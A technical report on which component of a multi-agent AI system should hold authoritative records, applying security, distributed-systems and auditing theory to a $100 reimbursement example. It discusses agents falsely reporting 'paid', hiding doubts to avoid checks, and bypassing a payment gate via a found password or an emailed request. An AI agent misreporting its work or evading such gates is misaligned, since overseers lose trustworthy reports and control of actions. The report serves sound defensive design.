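# Where to keep the authoritative record in a multi-agent AI system, and what agents may report themselves

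## State, records and reports in a multi-agent system

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work on one task together. Each agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions and what has happened so far, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a payment interface), reads the result and picks the next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a common layout, in which a lead agent plans the work and passes parts of it to subagents that run in parallel. More generally, an *orchestrator* is the component that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and a *worker agent* is a language-model agent that carries out one part. An orchestrator may be a language model or ordinary code.

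Not every multi-agent system has an orchestrator. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define an agent system by its agents, their shared environment, a communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and an orchestration policy. In a centralised system, the orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker. In a decentralised system, all agents can message each other. A hybrid system has an orchestrator but also allows some messages between peers. Independent agents send their output only to a component that joins the outputs together.

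A topology specifies which components communicate, but it doesn't determine which account to use when two components disagree. Each agent works from its own limited text and receives information about the others' work through *handoffs*, which are the messages, summaries or stored notes by which one component informs another. The system therefore holds several copies of the same fact, which can differ. The copy that the system treats as true when they differ is the *authoritative state*, and the component that keeps it is the *record holder*. A *self-report* is an agent's own statement of what it did, saw or finished. A designer has to decide which self-reports may become authoritative state, and after what check.

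### A $100 reimbursement

In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a $100 expense reimbursement to distinguish between delivering a message, authorising an action and executing it, which are easily confused.

An employee pays $100 for a hotel room and uploads the invoice. A claims agent reads the invoice, compares it with the company's expense policy and enters claim 1047 in the claims database. The orchestrator forwards the claim to an approving party, such as a manager or a group of managers of whom two must agree. The approving party signs an approval, and the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay claim 1047. The payment agent calls the payment service, a tool that sits in front of the company's bank account, and passes it the payee, the amount and the approval.

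So far there is only a request. If the payment service accepts it, the service *commits* the change, making it part of the authoritative state. The service's ledger now has a new row, and the account has $100 less. The service returns a reference number, which is a *receipt*, evidence from the executing tool or service that the action took place. The payment agent reports "paid" to the orchestrator, the orchestrator marks the step as finished, and the employee gets an email.

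Logs and a verifier usually accompany this chain. The logs record what happened along the way. The verifier, or checker, compares the result with what the task required. It can be a few lines of code that query the ledger, or an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether another agent succeeded. By the end, the payment is recorded in the service's ledger, the log of tool calls, the payment agent's message, the orchestrator's task list and the employee's inbox. If all goes well, nobody needs to know which of these records is authoritative.

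### Five kinds of information

*Environment state* is the condition of the things that agents act on, such as database rows, files or account balances. In an engineering post on evaluating agents, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes the idea exact with a postcondition, a yes-or-no test C on the state S′ that follows an action. C(S′) equals 1 only if S′ fully and correctly reflects all the expected effects. For the reimbursement it might read:

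C(S′) = [payment exists] ∧ [claim = 1047] ∧ [payee = the employee] ∧ [amount = $100]

A verifier that tests only the first bracket would accept a payment of $10 or a payment to a stranger. Someone who knows the business has to write the whole condition, because a system cannot infer it from the tool call alone.

The *action record* is the log of tool calls and their results, not the agent's description of them. It is usually written by the harness, the software that runs the model and makes the calls on its behalf. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways such a record can go wrong: it can omit something that happened, rewrite it, or fabricate something that did not happen. Even an accurate action record can mislead about the task. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate robots, notes that an agent may execute each action successfully and still fail the task.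 For example, the payment service may return "accepted" at 10:02 and the bank may reject the transfer at 10:40, in which case the log of the call is correct but the employee has not been paid.

*Task state* is the list of which steps are open, blocked, done or cancelled. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) derive each status from evidence. A step is DONE only if a verified execution of it exists, and BLOCKED while a step it depends on is unfinished. An agent's claim that it finished a step does not change the status. They also keep a separate permission for repeating a finished step. Without that permission check, if the payment agent on claim 1047 mistakes the employee's question about progress for an instruction to pay again, the employee gets $200. The ledger cannot replace the task list, because a missing payment could mean that the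 step is awaiting approval, that the employee cancelled it or that everyone forgot it.

*Authorisation* concerns who has permitted an action, and in what detail. In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, the tool checks that an approval is recent, matches the exact claim, object and action, and carries the signatures of enough entitled signers, such as any two of three managers. An approval can pass these checks and still rest on a falsehood, for example if two managers sign for a hotel stay that never took place. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, also distinguish a confirmation from a grant. A click on "OK" in the agent's own chat window is a confirmation, and the agent's side writes the record of it. A grant comes from a separate authorisation server and specifies what it covers, here $100 to this employee for claim 1047.

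Only the agent can supply its intention, its uncertainty, and any observation that nobody else made. Suppose the photo of the invoice is blurred, and the claims agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it shows $100 rather than $160. Others can look at the photo again, but no database holds the 70%. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's belief, *q*, from the confidence it submits, *r*, because the submitted figure affects how the platform ranks the agents' answers. The experimenters fix *q* before the agent reports under any particular reward rule. This is a sensible stand-in for the agent's belief, though the model still produced *q* on request, and whether it counts as a belief is a separate question. If the claims agent phones the hotel and nobody records the call, the clerk's answer survives only in the agent's report. A recording would make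 the answer part of the action record, so better logging reduces what only the agent can supply but does not eliminate it.

### Four places to keep the record

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent keep its own record, which makes the record and the agent's self-report the same text. In one of the set-ups that Zhang and colleagues build, the agent writes a status line for each step, the system shows those lines back to it at every turn, and nothing checks them.

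The orchestrator can keep the record instead. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, has a task ledger with an identifier, a description, an owner and a status for each task. Only the orchestrator can write to it, so a worker can't edit its own status. But if the orchestrator reads only the worker's message before updating the ledger, the ledger still records only the worker's claim. Information can also be distorted in handoffs, so Anthropic recommends that subagents store some outputs in an external system and pass the lead agent a reference, to avoid a "game of telephone". It also helps if a handoff includes a *verification status*, a note of whether anyone has checked the claim and who did.

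Alternatively, the system being acted on can keep the record. The payment agent can ask the payment service for a payment but cannot write to its ledger. Some systems extend this pattern to other kinds of state by having code validate every proposed change before it commits. The ledger is the natural authority on payments, but not on whether the company owed them.

Finally, an independent log or several parties can hold the authoritative record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it to a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Figuera concedes that an agent that never calls the service leaves no receipt, and that a service colluding with the agent's operator can sign whatever the two agree on. Zhao and colleagues split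 the record among three writers: the agent, the authorisation server and the gateway through which every action must pass. An auditor then compares what they wrote.

Suppose now that the payment agent reports "paid" and no payment exists.

| Record holder | What the record contains | When the falsehood comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | "Claim 1047: done, $100 paid" | When the employee complains |
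| Orchestrator | "Done" if it accepted the message; "open" if it required a receipt | At once if it required a receipt, otherwise as above |
| Payment service | No row for claim 1047 | When somebody queries the ledger; until then the orchestrator may act on "paid" |
| Independent log or several parties | An approval from one writer, and no payment receipt from another | When somebody compares the entries, provided the log would hold a receipt for every payment |

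The proviso in the last row comes from Zhao and colleagues, who require a complete record before an absence can count against a claim, and otherwise return the verdict "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains (in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before) help check a record's integrity by revealing later changes to its entries, but they can't establish that it is complete, because they can't reveal an event that nobody entered.

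Which of these four categories the harness's log belongs to depends on whom one distrusts. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the runtime, the software in which the agent runs, issue one signed receipt for each tool call, so that a checker can find calls that the model invented or left out. The receipts are an outside record if the concern is that the model misdescribes its own work, but they are a self-report if the concern is the company that operates the agent, because that company controls the runtime.

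### When report and record disagree

Suppose the payment agent reports "paid" to the orchestrator, but a query to the ledger returns nothing. The agent may have skipped the call and claimed a payment it knew it had not made, perhaps because its training rewarded finished steps. This is deliberate misreporting, or cheating. The agent may instead have made an honest error if the call timed out and it took an ambiguous reply for success. It is also possible that the agent is right and the error lies in the central record or its checker. The payment may have gone through but not yet appear in the ledger, or the checker may have searched under the wrong claim number. *Verified Tool Calls* includes such delayed visibility among its failure modes. In these cases, a system that always trusts the central record over the agent will reach the wrong conclusion.

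A checker can pass an execution that does not fulfil the instruction, or fail one that does. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), which concerns the success checkers of simulated robot tasks, calls the first error "phantom success" and the second "silent failure". A ledger check that ignores the amount produces phantom successes, while one that requires a single transfer of $100 produces a silent failure if the service legitimately sends two of $50. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) tolerates checks that miss real successes but forbids checks that pass false ones, reasoning that a run which cannot pass its check will stop and report that it has not succeeded. For payments, that preference is safe only if the run does stop, because trying again after a silent failure costs the company another $100.

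Researchers can count false reports without deciding among these motives. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines *false success* as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the environment state. Applying this definition requires the claim and the state, both of which are recorded. A failed run in which the agent admits the failure counts as an honest failure. *CodeActionBench* (2026) similarly compares a yes-or-no success claim with an independent verifier's result, and it also counts claims of failure after a success. It counts runs that end without any claim separately, since an agent that ran out of budget never gave its judgement.

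*CodeActionBench* uses "overclaim" for what is called false success here. In this report, *overclaiming* has the narrower meaning of reporting work that the agent's own action record shows it did not do. Either can happen without the other. If a payment agent calls the payment service, reports "paid" and then sees the bank reject the transfer, its report is a false success but not an overclaim. If it reports a call that is not in the log, it has overclaimed, even if a human clerk happened to pay the claim that morning.

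Neither label proves that the agent lied. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), on agents that act in simulated physical environments, suggests that a false report after no progress may mean that the model misjudged the task or that it uses the report as a default way to exit. Its behavioural data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the report counts as false either way. The rates that researchers have measured on several benchmarks are strictly rates of disagreement between agents' claims and a checker, so whenever the checker fails silently, a truthful agent's report looks false. Motive matters when choosing a remedy. Showing the agent the ledger may well correct a misjudgment, but it would probably do little about an agent with a reason to misreport. A ledger that the agent cannot write to protects the payment record in both cases, but it doesn't help with the blurred invoice, where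 there is only the agent's word to go on.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs from security, distributed computing and auditing can show that a given arrangement of records cannot support a given conclusion, whichever model it uses. These proofs depend on their assumptions, usually including the large one that an outside writer records accurately. Measurements of agents' reports show how often agents falsely report success on particular tasks, with particular models and checkers. Built systems show that an arrangement is feasible and what resources it takes to run, but Zhang and colleagues object that each is evaluated as a whole, so nobody can tell how much of its reliability comes from how it handles state. Controlled experiments address this problem by holding the model and task fixed while varying one thing, such as whether the agent merely sees the task state or a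 gate enforces it. Their tasks tend to be synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues state that their design does not establish how often the failures they study occur in deployment.

Records of deployments and incidents come from real use, but they rarely include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Another difficulty is that whoever investigates a disputed run was not there, as Dai and colleagues observe, and has only the record that the harness wrote.

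## What security and distributed-systems theory says about who can be trusted with a record

Most of the theory on who may write a record is decades older than language models. It deals with programs, clerks, game players and networked computers, and it generally assumes that some of them are faulty or dishonest without trying to establish which. This approach suits AI agents because their motives are hard to determine. But each result depends on assumptions about the components, and some of those fail when a component is a language model.

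### A gate that every action must pass

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, with only the operating system keeping their data apart. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, identified the main threat as a malicious user who already has access and writes programs that attack the system from inside. Operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, and much of that code had unrestricted access to memory. A flaw almost anywhere could give such a user control of the machine, and nobody could check that much code.

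The remedy was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed that kind of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every attempt goes through it, including the operating system's own, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test.

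For the reimbursement, the monitor would be a piece of code in front of the claims database and the payment service. It would let the claims agent enter claims and let the payment agent request payment of an approved claim, and it would refuse everything else. No agent could edit this code or its list of permissions, including agents that write and deploy software. The orchestrator's requests would have to go through the monitor too. The size requirement is a reason not to use a language model as the monitor. Nobody can test a model with billions of parameters as thoroughly as an engineer can test a few hundred lines of code that compare a claim number, an amount and a signature.

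Anderson also noticed that on most systems a service routine couldn't identify its caller, so it couldn't check whether the request was valid. A multi-agent system has the same weakness if all its agents share one set of credentials, because the payment service receives the company's key and can't identify which agent used it. Under the 1972 rule, an operating-system service acting for a user should have only that user's rights. By analogy, an orchestrator forwarding the claims agent's request should have only that agent's rights while doing so.

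A reference monitor covers only the actions that pass through it. If a payment agent also has a general-purpose terminal and finds the bank password in a file, it can make payments that bypass the monitor. It could also email a manager and ask her to make the transfer by hand, in which case the monitor would detect at most an ordinary email. And an agent permitted to fill in the "reason for expense" field can enter a false reason.

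### Valid changes and divided duties

Businesses have long had to deal with authorised people who enter false data. Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that military security was mostly about who could read data, whereas a company worries that its own staff will corrupt the books by mistake or for gain.

Part of their answer is the *well-formed transaction*, a procedure that takes the data from one valid state to another. Staff may change protected data only through such procedures. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment has to appear in two accounts that balance. Under this rule, the payment agent would have a tool called something like "pay approved claim" instead of one for editing ledger rows. The tool would either deduct $100, mark claim 1047 as paid and add a log entry, or do nothing. An agent's message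 "paid" is outside input, like typed text, and the model treats such input as untrusted until a certified procedure has turned it into valid data or rejected it.

The other part is *separation of duty*, which aims to keep the records in line with the outside world. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so an employee who invents a purchase needs accomplices. A computer can check that two accounts balance but not that a crate arrived, so the company relies on several people who each see a different part of the purchase.

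Clark and Wilson conceded that this fails if the staff collude, and suggested assigning people to the steps at random so that colluders can't count on working together. Random assignment doesn't help when every agent is a copy of the same model. Because the agents share the same weights, a doctored invoice that misleads the claims agent will probably mislead an approving agent too, even if the two have never exchanged a message. Dividing the work can still be worthwhile if the agents see different evidence. An approving agent that looks up the hotel's booking can catch a forgery that a claims agent missed in the photo, but most of the protection then comes from the booking system, not the second agent.

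### The final check belongs where the knowledge is

A gate or a division of duties does not establish which component can verify that the job is finished. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses this problem for computer networks, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return wrong data, the software may make a copying error, the processor may have a momentary fault, the network may lose or repeat a packet, and either computer may crash halfway.

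A designer could reinforce every one of these steps, or use a single check at the end. For that check, B reads the finished copy back from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends the checksum to A. A declares the transfer complete only if it matches the checksum of the original. The designer needs this check even if the network is perfectly reliable, because that removes only one of the threats. Once the check exists, a better network only reduces the number of retries. The general principle, called the *end-to-end argument*, is that the layers in between cannot completely provide a function that depends on knowledge held by the application at the ends.

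The paper describes a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this guaranteed reliable transmission, but one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its own memory, where the checksum didn't protect it. The swaps corrupted some of an operating system's source files, whose owners had to compare them by hand with old listings. A chain of agents has the same weakness if each agent confirms only that it received the previous message intact, because an agent can still change $100 to $160 when it writes its summary.

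A related mistake is to treat proof of delivery as proof of action. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent back an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These were of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. Only the target application can confirm that. For a payment, the target application is the payment service. The payment agent only passes on the request, so its report of "paid" does not confirm that the payment was made.

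Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the ends takes care. In a live phone call, damaged sound is tolerable because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Accuracy matters more in a recorded message, since the listener can't ask. For claim 1047, the right end depends on what someone wants to know. The service's ledger settles whether the service paid, the employee's bank settles whether the money arrived, and only the hotel can confirm the stay.

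Two assumptions behind the file-transfer example don't carry over to payments by agents. One is that trying again is harmless. Copying a file twice wastes a little time, but paying twice costs $100. The network can't prevent this, because a request that a program resends before getting a reply looks like a new message. The application has to recognise its own duplicates, so the payment service should refuse a second payment for claim 1047 whatever the agents request. The other assumption is that computer B makes errors but doesn't lie. If A had sent the checksum along with the file, B could return the checksum without storing anything. An orchestrator takes a similar risk when it asks the payment agent to check the ledger, so it should query the ledger itself.

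Checks along the way still save work. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a file of 500 messages with a probability below 1%. A long chain of agent steps with only a final check would likewise spend most of its time starting again.

### Authoritative servers and sealed moves in games

Players of online games control their own computers and may have a motive to cheat. The usual defence is an *authoritative server*. Each player's computer, the client, sends only inputs such as "move forward" or "fire". The server applies the rules of the game to compute positions and hits, and its result is final. A modified client can't falsely claim a hit, because the server accepts no message of that kind. An orchestrator can follow the same pattern by accepting only payment requests from the payment agent and setting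 the status of claim 1047 from the payment service's response.

Many games use *client-side prediction* because they would feel slow if the client waited for the server before showing anything. Suppose a character stands at position 10 and the player presses "forward" three times. The client numbers the inputs 1, 2 and 3, sends them to the server and immediately shows the character at 13. The server then reports that the character was still at 10 after input 1, because another player had pushed it back a step. The client resets the position to 10, reapplies inputs 2 and 3, which the server has yet to process, and shows the character at 12, so the player sees a small jerk.

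An orchestrator can similarly treat a payment as provisionally complete. While it waits for the ledger, it can draft the employee's email and prepare the next claim, then discard this work if the payment fails. But prediction works only for state that the system can recompute, so the orchestrator shouldn't send the email until the ledger confirms the payment, because it can't take the email back once the employee has read it.

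A game server can be authoritative because it holds all the rules and can calculate every outcome. No component of a multi-agent system can calculate whether an agent's summary of an invoice is fair. A game server also accepts any legal input, so it doesn't stop a cheating program that uses legal inputs to aim perfectly. The same design wouldn't stop a payment agent from submitting a well-formed request to pay a bogus claim.

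Some games have no server, and the players' computers exchange moves directly. *Cheat-Proof Playout for Centralized and Distributed Online Games* (Baughman and Levine, 2001) points out that a player could then wait to see the others' moves before choosing, and blame the delay on the network. Its *lockstep* protocol splits each round into two stages. Every player first sends a cryptographic hash of their move, which commits them to the move without revealing it. Players reveal their moves only after all the hashes have arrived, and each computer checks the moves against the hashes. If there are only a few possible moves, an opponent could hash them all and compare, so a player needs to add a random number to the move before hashing it. Everyone has to wait for the slowest player, and a player who refuses to reveal a move can halt the game.

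Three approving agents could use the same procedure to seal their verdicts on claim 1047, so that none could copy another's. But if they are copies of one model looking at the same misleading photo, they may well reach the same wrong verdict.

### What a hash chain can expose

Hashes can also protect a record after someone has written it. Suppose the log for claim 1047 has three entries:

- e₁: the employee claims $100 for a hotel room
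- e₂: the approving party approves $100
- e₃: the payment service pays $100

In a *hash chain*, the fingerprint of each entry is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ). H is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, and h₀ is a fixed public starting value. So:

h₁ = H(h₀, e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Now the log's keeper changes the claim in e₁ from $100 to $160. This changes h₁, which changes h₂, which changes h₃. But the keeper can quickly recalculate all three and present a chain in which every hash is correct. An outsider can detect the edit only if they kept one of the original hashes. Suppose the employee kept h₂. She can expose a change to the claim or the approval, but the keeper can still rewrite or delete the payment entry, because h₂ doesn't depend on it. She needs h₃ to expose a change to any of the three entries.

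Even an outsider with h₃ can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the payment agent writes e₃ without making a payment, h₃ still matches the false entry. If the agent pays the claim twice but logs one payment, the chain still has three entries and three correct hashes. To detect either problem, someone has to compare the log with evidence from another source.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that makes such comparisons among computers whose owners don't trust each other. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. It attaches a signed hash to every message, and the recipient returns its own signed hash with the acknowledgement, so each side holds evidence of what the other has logged.

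A dishonest node might keep two logs and show a different one to each partner. In the PeerReview paper's example, a server with 10 units of a resource grants 5 to one client and 8 to another, and each client sees a legal grant. PeerReview assigns every node a set of *witnesses*, other nodes that collect the signed hashes the node has given its partners and request the log entries that connect them. If the server can't produce a single log that contains all those hashes, the witnesses have proof of tampering. If it can, the log shows both grants, which total more than the 10 units available.

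The witnesses also replay the log. They start a reference copy of the node's software from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. Any discrepancy is evidence that other nodes can check for themselves. A node that fails to respond is only "suspected", because the network may be slow. It can clear itself by responding later.

This procedure works if the node or at least one of its witnesses is correct, and it detects faults only after they have affected a correct node. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this is insufficient when a fault does irreparable damage, as when a cash machine pays out money. The agents' payment service has much the same problem, so it needs a gate before the payment as well as witnesses afterwards. If every fault must be detected, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the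 system to hundreds of nodes. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces the growth to logarithmic.

The harder problem for language-model agents is that replay requires deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. Agents usually choose their words partly at random, so a witness that reran an honest payment agent could get a different message. A designer can record the model's output as one more input and replay only the ordinary code around it. This fits event-sourced agent systems, which rebuild their state from a log of events. The witnesses can then prove that the harness released a payment without an approval, but they can't tell whether the model read the invoice correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same limit with a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log may be in order, and exposing the error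 takes another weather station or a satellite image.

### Agreement between several record holders

A system can keep copies of a record with several holders and rely on the honest majority, instead of checking a single holder. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how large that majority has to be in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In the problem, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenant generals. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may tell different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

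If one of three parties is faulty and messages are unsigned, the parties can't guarantee that honest record holders will agree with each other and correctly record an honest approving party's decision. Suppose an approving party sends its decision on claim 1047 to two record holders, Ann and Ben. In the first case, the approving party is honest and sends "pay" to both, but Ben is faulty and tells Ann that he received "refuse". In the second case, the approving party is faulty and sends "pay" to Ann and "refuse" to Ben, and Ben truthfully tells Ann that he received "refuse". Ann receives the same messages in both cases. She has to record "pay" in the first case because the approving party is honest, so she also records "pay" in the second. By the same reasoning, Ben records "refuse" in the second case, so two honest record holders have different records.

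With a third record holder, the honest holders can compare what they received and take the majority. In general, tolerating m faulty parties requires at least 3m + 1 parties, so one fault requires four and two faults require seven. The proof relies on the fact that three parties cannot tolerate one fault. If 3m parties could tolerate m faults, three parties could tolerate one by each simulating m of the 3m parties.

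Unforgeable signatures remove this bound. If the approving party signs both "pay" and "refuse", Ann and Ben can show each other the two signed orders and know that the approving party is faulty. They can then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as refusing any claim with contradictory orders. Lamport and colleagues give a signed-message solution that works for any number of traitors, but it still assumes that messages arrive and that a party can notice when one is missing. The bound applies to keeping several copies of the record identical, so it doesn't rule out a policy such as requiring two of three managers to sign, which sets how much consent a payment needs.

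Counting copies of a language model towards the 3m + 1 parties needed to tolerate m faulty ones is risky, because m includes every faulty party, whatever the cause. If one misleading invoice fools all four copies of a model, then m = 4 and the system would need 13 parties. Adding nine more copies of the same model would raise m to 13 if the invoice fooled them too, so no number of copies is enough when the fault affects all of them. Copies won't always fail together, since their prompts differ and their outputs are partly random, and they do protect against separate failures such as a crashed server. But the theorem guarantees nothing without a limit on how many fail at once. It suits replicated databases better than replicated opinions, although databases that run the same faulty software can also fail together.

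Agreement doesn't make a record true either. Lamport and colleagues note that their algorithms ensure only that all working processors use the same input value, which may be meaningless if the input device is faulty. They recommend several separate input devices for an important value, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Four record holders can agree that a blurred invoice shows $160 and all be wrong. The hotel's own copy or the employee's card statement would help more than a fifth reader of the same photo.

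### When agents have to wait for each other

Agreement takes time because components must wait for messages. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) cites measurements in which advanced multiprocessor data stores spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while a store designed to avoid it ran more than a hundred times faster. Under the CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can run across several machines without coordination and still give consistent results if and only if it is *monotonic*, meaning that more input never invalidates earlier output. Formally, a program P is monotonic if P(S) is contained in P(T) whenever the input set S is contained in T.

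Two problems from distributed databases and memory management illustrate the difference. A deadlock is a cycle of transactions that wait for each other. A machine that finds such a cycle can report it at once, because further information can only reveal more cycles. Garbage collection deletes objects that nothing refers to. A machine that finds no reference to an object must hear from every other machine before deleting it, because any of them may hold a reference.

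Collecting evidence for claim 1047 is like searching for deadlocks, because agents can add invoices, emails and booking records in any order and every copy of the file eventually contains the same set. Checking that nobody has paid the claim yet is like garbage collection, because one new fact can overturn the result. If two payment agents each check their own copy and find no payment, both may pay, and the employee gets $200. The agents can therefore gather evidence in parallel, but they need to settle in one place whether the claim is still unpaid.

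Sometimes a designer can turn a non-monotonic step into a monotonic one. In an online shop, adding items to a basket needs no coordination, but if the checkout message arrives before some of the additions, those items are left out of the order. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a design in which the checkout message lists every update it depends on, and each server waits until it has processed them all. Similarly, an approval for claim 1047 could list the documents it relies on, and the payment service would hold the payment until it had every one.

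The earlier proofs covered only database queries on a particular model of a network. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to a much wider range of specifications and identifies which irrevocable decisions a non-monotonic specification requires. Its example is an election with three voters who can't change their votes, which has the same form as a payment that needs approval from two of three managers. Once two managers have approved, the payment can go ahead without the third, because the last vote can't change the result. If one has approved and one has refused, the system can safely report "no majority yet", because any later result adds to that report without contradicting it. To announce "no majority" as the final result, the system first has to close the vote so that a late ballot can't contradict the announcement.

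Hellerstein uses the same reasoning to decide where coordination belongs. In a common design, several servers agree on the order of entries in a log and then update their copies of a database from it. The servers make all the irrevocable decisions when they agree on the log, so any further coordination among the copies is wasted. For a team of agents, this favours a single ordered log of accepted changes, with each agent free to read its own copy.

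Language models can change what a message claims while passing it on. If an orchestrator shortens "no majority yet" to "not approved", it turns an interim report into a final one, and the employee may get a rejection while the third manager is still deciding. A model's answer can also depend on the order of the messages in its prompt, even when the task itself is monotonic. Ordinary code that adds votes to a set and counts them has neither problem, so code should tally the approvals, and the orchestrator should pass on the resulting status unchanged.

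## When a self-report can be accepted: the theory of auditing

Even when agents can't write to the ledger and code tallies the approvals, the system must rely on agents' reports for some facts. For example, the claims agent reports that the blurred invoice shows $100. Checking this may mean phoning the hotel, and phoning about every invoice may cost more than the errors would. Tax authorities, insurers and lenders have the same problem with people, and economists have worked out when it makes sense to accept a report unchecked. Their results assume that whoever makes the report responds to gains and losses, and a language model may not.

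### How often to check

The basic calculation is easiest to follow with a person. Suppose an employee claims $100 for a hotel night that never happened. If nobody finds out, she gains g = $100. If the company finds out, she gets nothing and pays a penalty of F = $400. The company audits a fraction p of claims, and an audit exposes a false claim with probability d. Her chance of getting caught is therefore pd, and her expected gain from the false claim is:

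(1 − pd)g − pdF

If she makes no claim, she gains nothing. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when the expression above is zero or less, which rearranges to:

pd ≥ g / (g + F)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 100/500, or 0.2. If an audit exposes half of the false claims it examines (d = 0.5), the company has to audit at least 40% of claims. At exactly 40%, a false claim gives her an 80% chance of gaining $100 and a 20% chance of losing $400, so her expected gain is zero.

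A higher penalty allows fewer audits. At F = $900, the company needs to audit only 20% of claims. But if audits expose fewer than one false claim in five, a $400 penalty isn't enough even when the company audits everything. If the company only refuses the $100 when it catches her, F is zero and pd must equal 1, so the company has to audit every claim and catch every false one. An agent system is in the same position if the only consequence of a false "paid" is that the agent has to redo the step.

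### Honest mistakes

Penalties don't deter someone who sincerely believes a false report. Audits can still be worthwhile, because they catch some mistakes before they cost anything. Suppose a fraction e of the claims agent's readings is wrong, each undetected error costs the company L, and an audit costs c. The average audit prevents a loss of e × d × L, so it pays for itself when:

c < edL

With e = 0.05, d = 0.9 and L = $100, the limit is $4.50 per claim. On average, five out of 100 claims are wrong, and auditing all 100 catches 4.5 of these errors and prevents $450 in losses. A database query costs far less than $4.50. A ten-minute phone call by an employee who earns $30 an hour costs $5, so phoning about every claim loses money.

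Phoning about only some of the photos may still be worthwhile. Suppose a fifth of the photos are blurred, and the agent misreads 17% of those but only 2% of the clear ones. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the most worth paying for a call is $15.30 for a blurred photo and $1.80 for a clear one, so the $5 call is worth making only for the blurred photos. The agent's statement that a photo is hard to read is therefore useful because it helps identify which photos are worth a call.

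This only works if the agent has no reason to hide its doubts. If its training favoured claims that went through without a check, it may have learned to describe blurred photos as clear. The company can guard against this by also auditing a small random sample of the photos that the agent calls clear. The company needs such a sample anyway to estimate e, because auditing only suspicious claims would make the agent look worse than it is.

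### Checking the reports that benefit the reporter

A bond pays the lender the same amount whether the firm has a good year or a spectacular one, and an insurance policy with a deductible pays nothing for small losses. In principle, both sides could do better by sharing more of the risk. Townsend (1979) argued in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* that they don't because only one side knows the outcome, and proving it to the other costs money.

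In one version of Townsend's model, a firm's owner will privately learn the return on a project. Beforehand, she and an investor agree which returns will lead to an audit and what she will pay in each case. Once she knows the return, she decides whether to ask for an audit. Without an audit, her payment has to be a fixed amount C, because if it depended on her word, she would always report the return that cost her least. With an audit, her payment plus the cost of the audit has to be less than C, or she would never ask for one. Townsend proves, under further assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when the return is below a threshold.

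Suppose a firm owes C = $60 and an audit costs $5. If the firm earned $100, it pays the $60 without an audit. If it earned $40, it can't pay, so it declares bankruptcy, bears the cost of the audit and hands over perhaps $30. A firm that earned $100 gains nothing by claiming to have earned $40, because the audit would find the other $60. The threshold depends on the cost of an audit. In an example where that cost is proportional to the insurance payout, the parties audit every outcome if audits are free, and hardly any as the cost approaches the payout.

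The reason for the fixed payment applies to agents too. If "paid" earns the payment agent a better score than "not paid" and nobody checks either message, training will favour "paid" regardless of what happened. The firm gains by reporting a low return, but the payment agent gains by reporting "paid", so that is the message to compare with the ledger. A "not paid" report needs less checking for cheating, but it can still be an honest mistake, so the orchestrator should query the ledger before any second attempt.

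Townsend also showed that auditing low returns at random can be better than always auditing them, which he called "a major criticism" of his own simpler scheme. If the owner would lose enough when caught, she will still report honestly when the probability of an audit is slightly below one, and the parties save part of the audit cost. If losing everything would be unboundedly bad for her, the probability can fall almost to zero. The deterrence formula also allows rare audits when the penalty is large. With a penalty of $9,900 and d = 0.5, auditing 2% of claims is enough to deter a false claim for $100.

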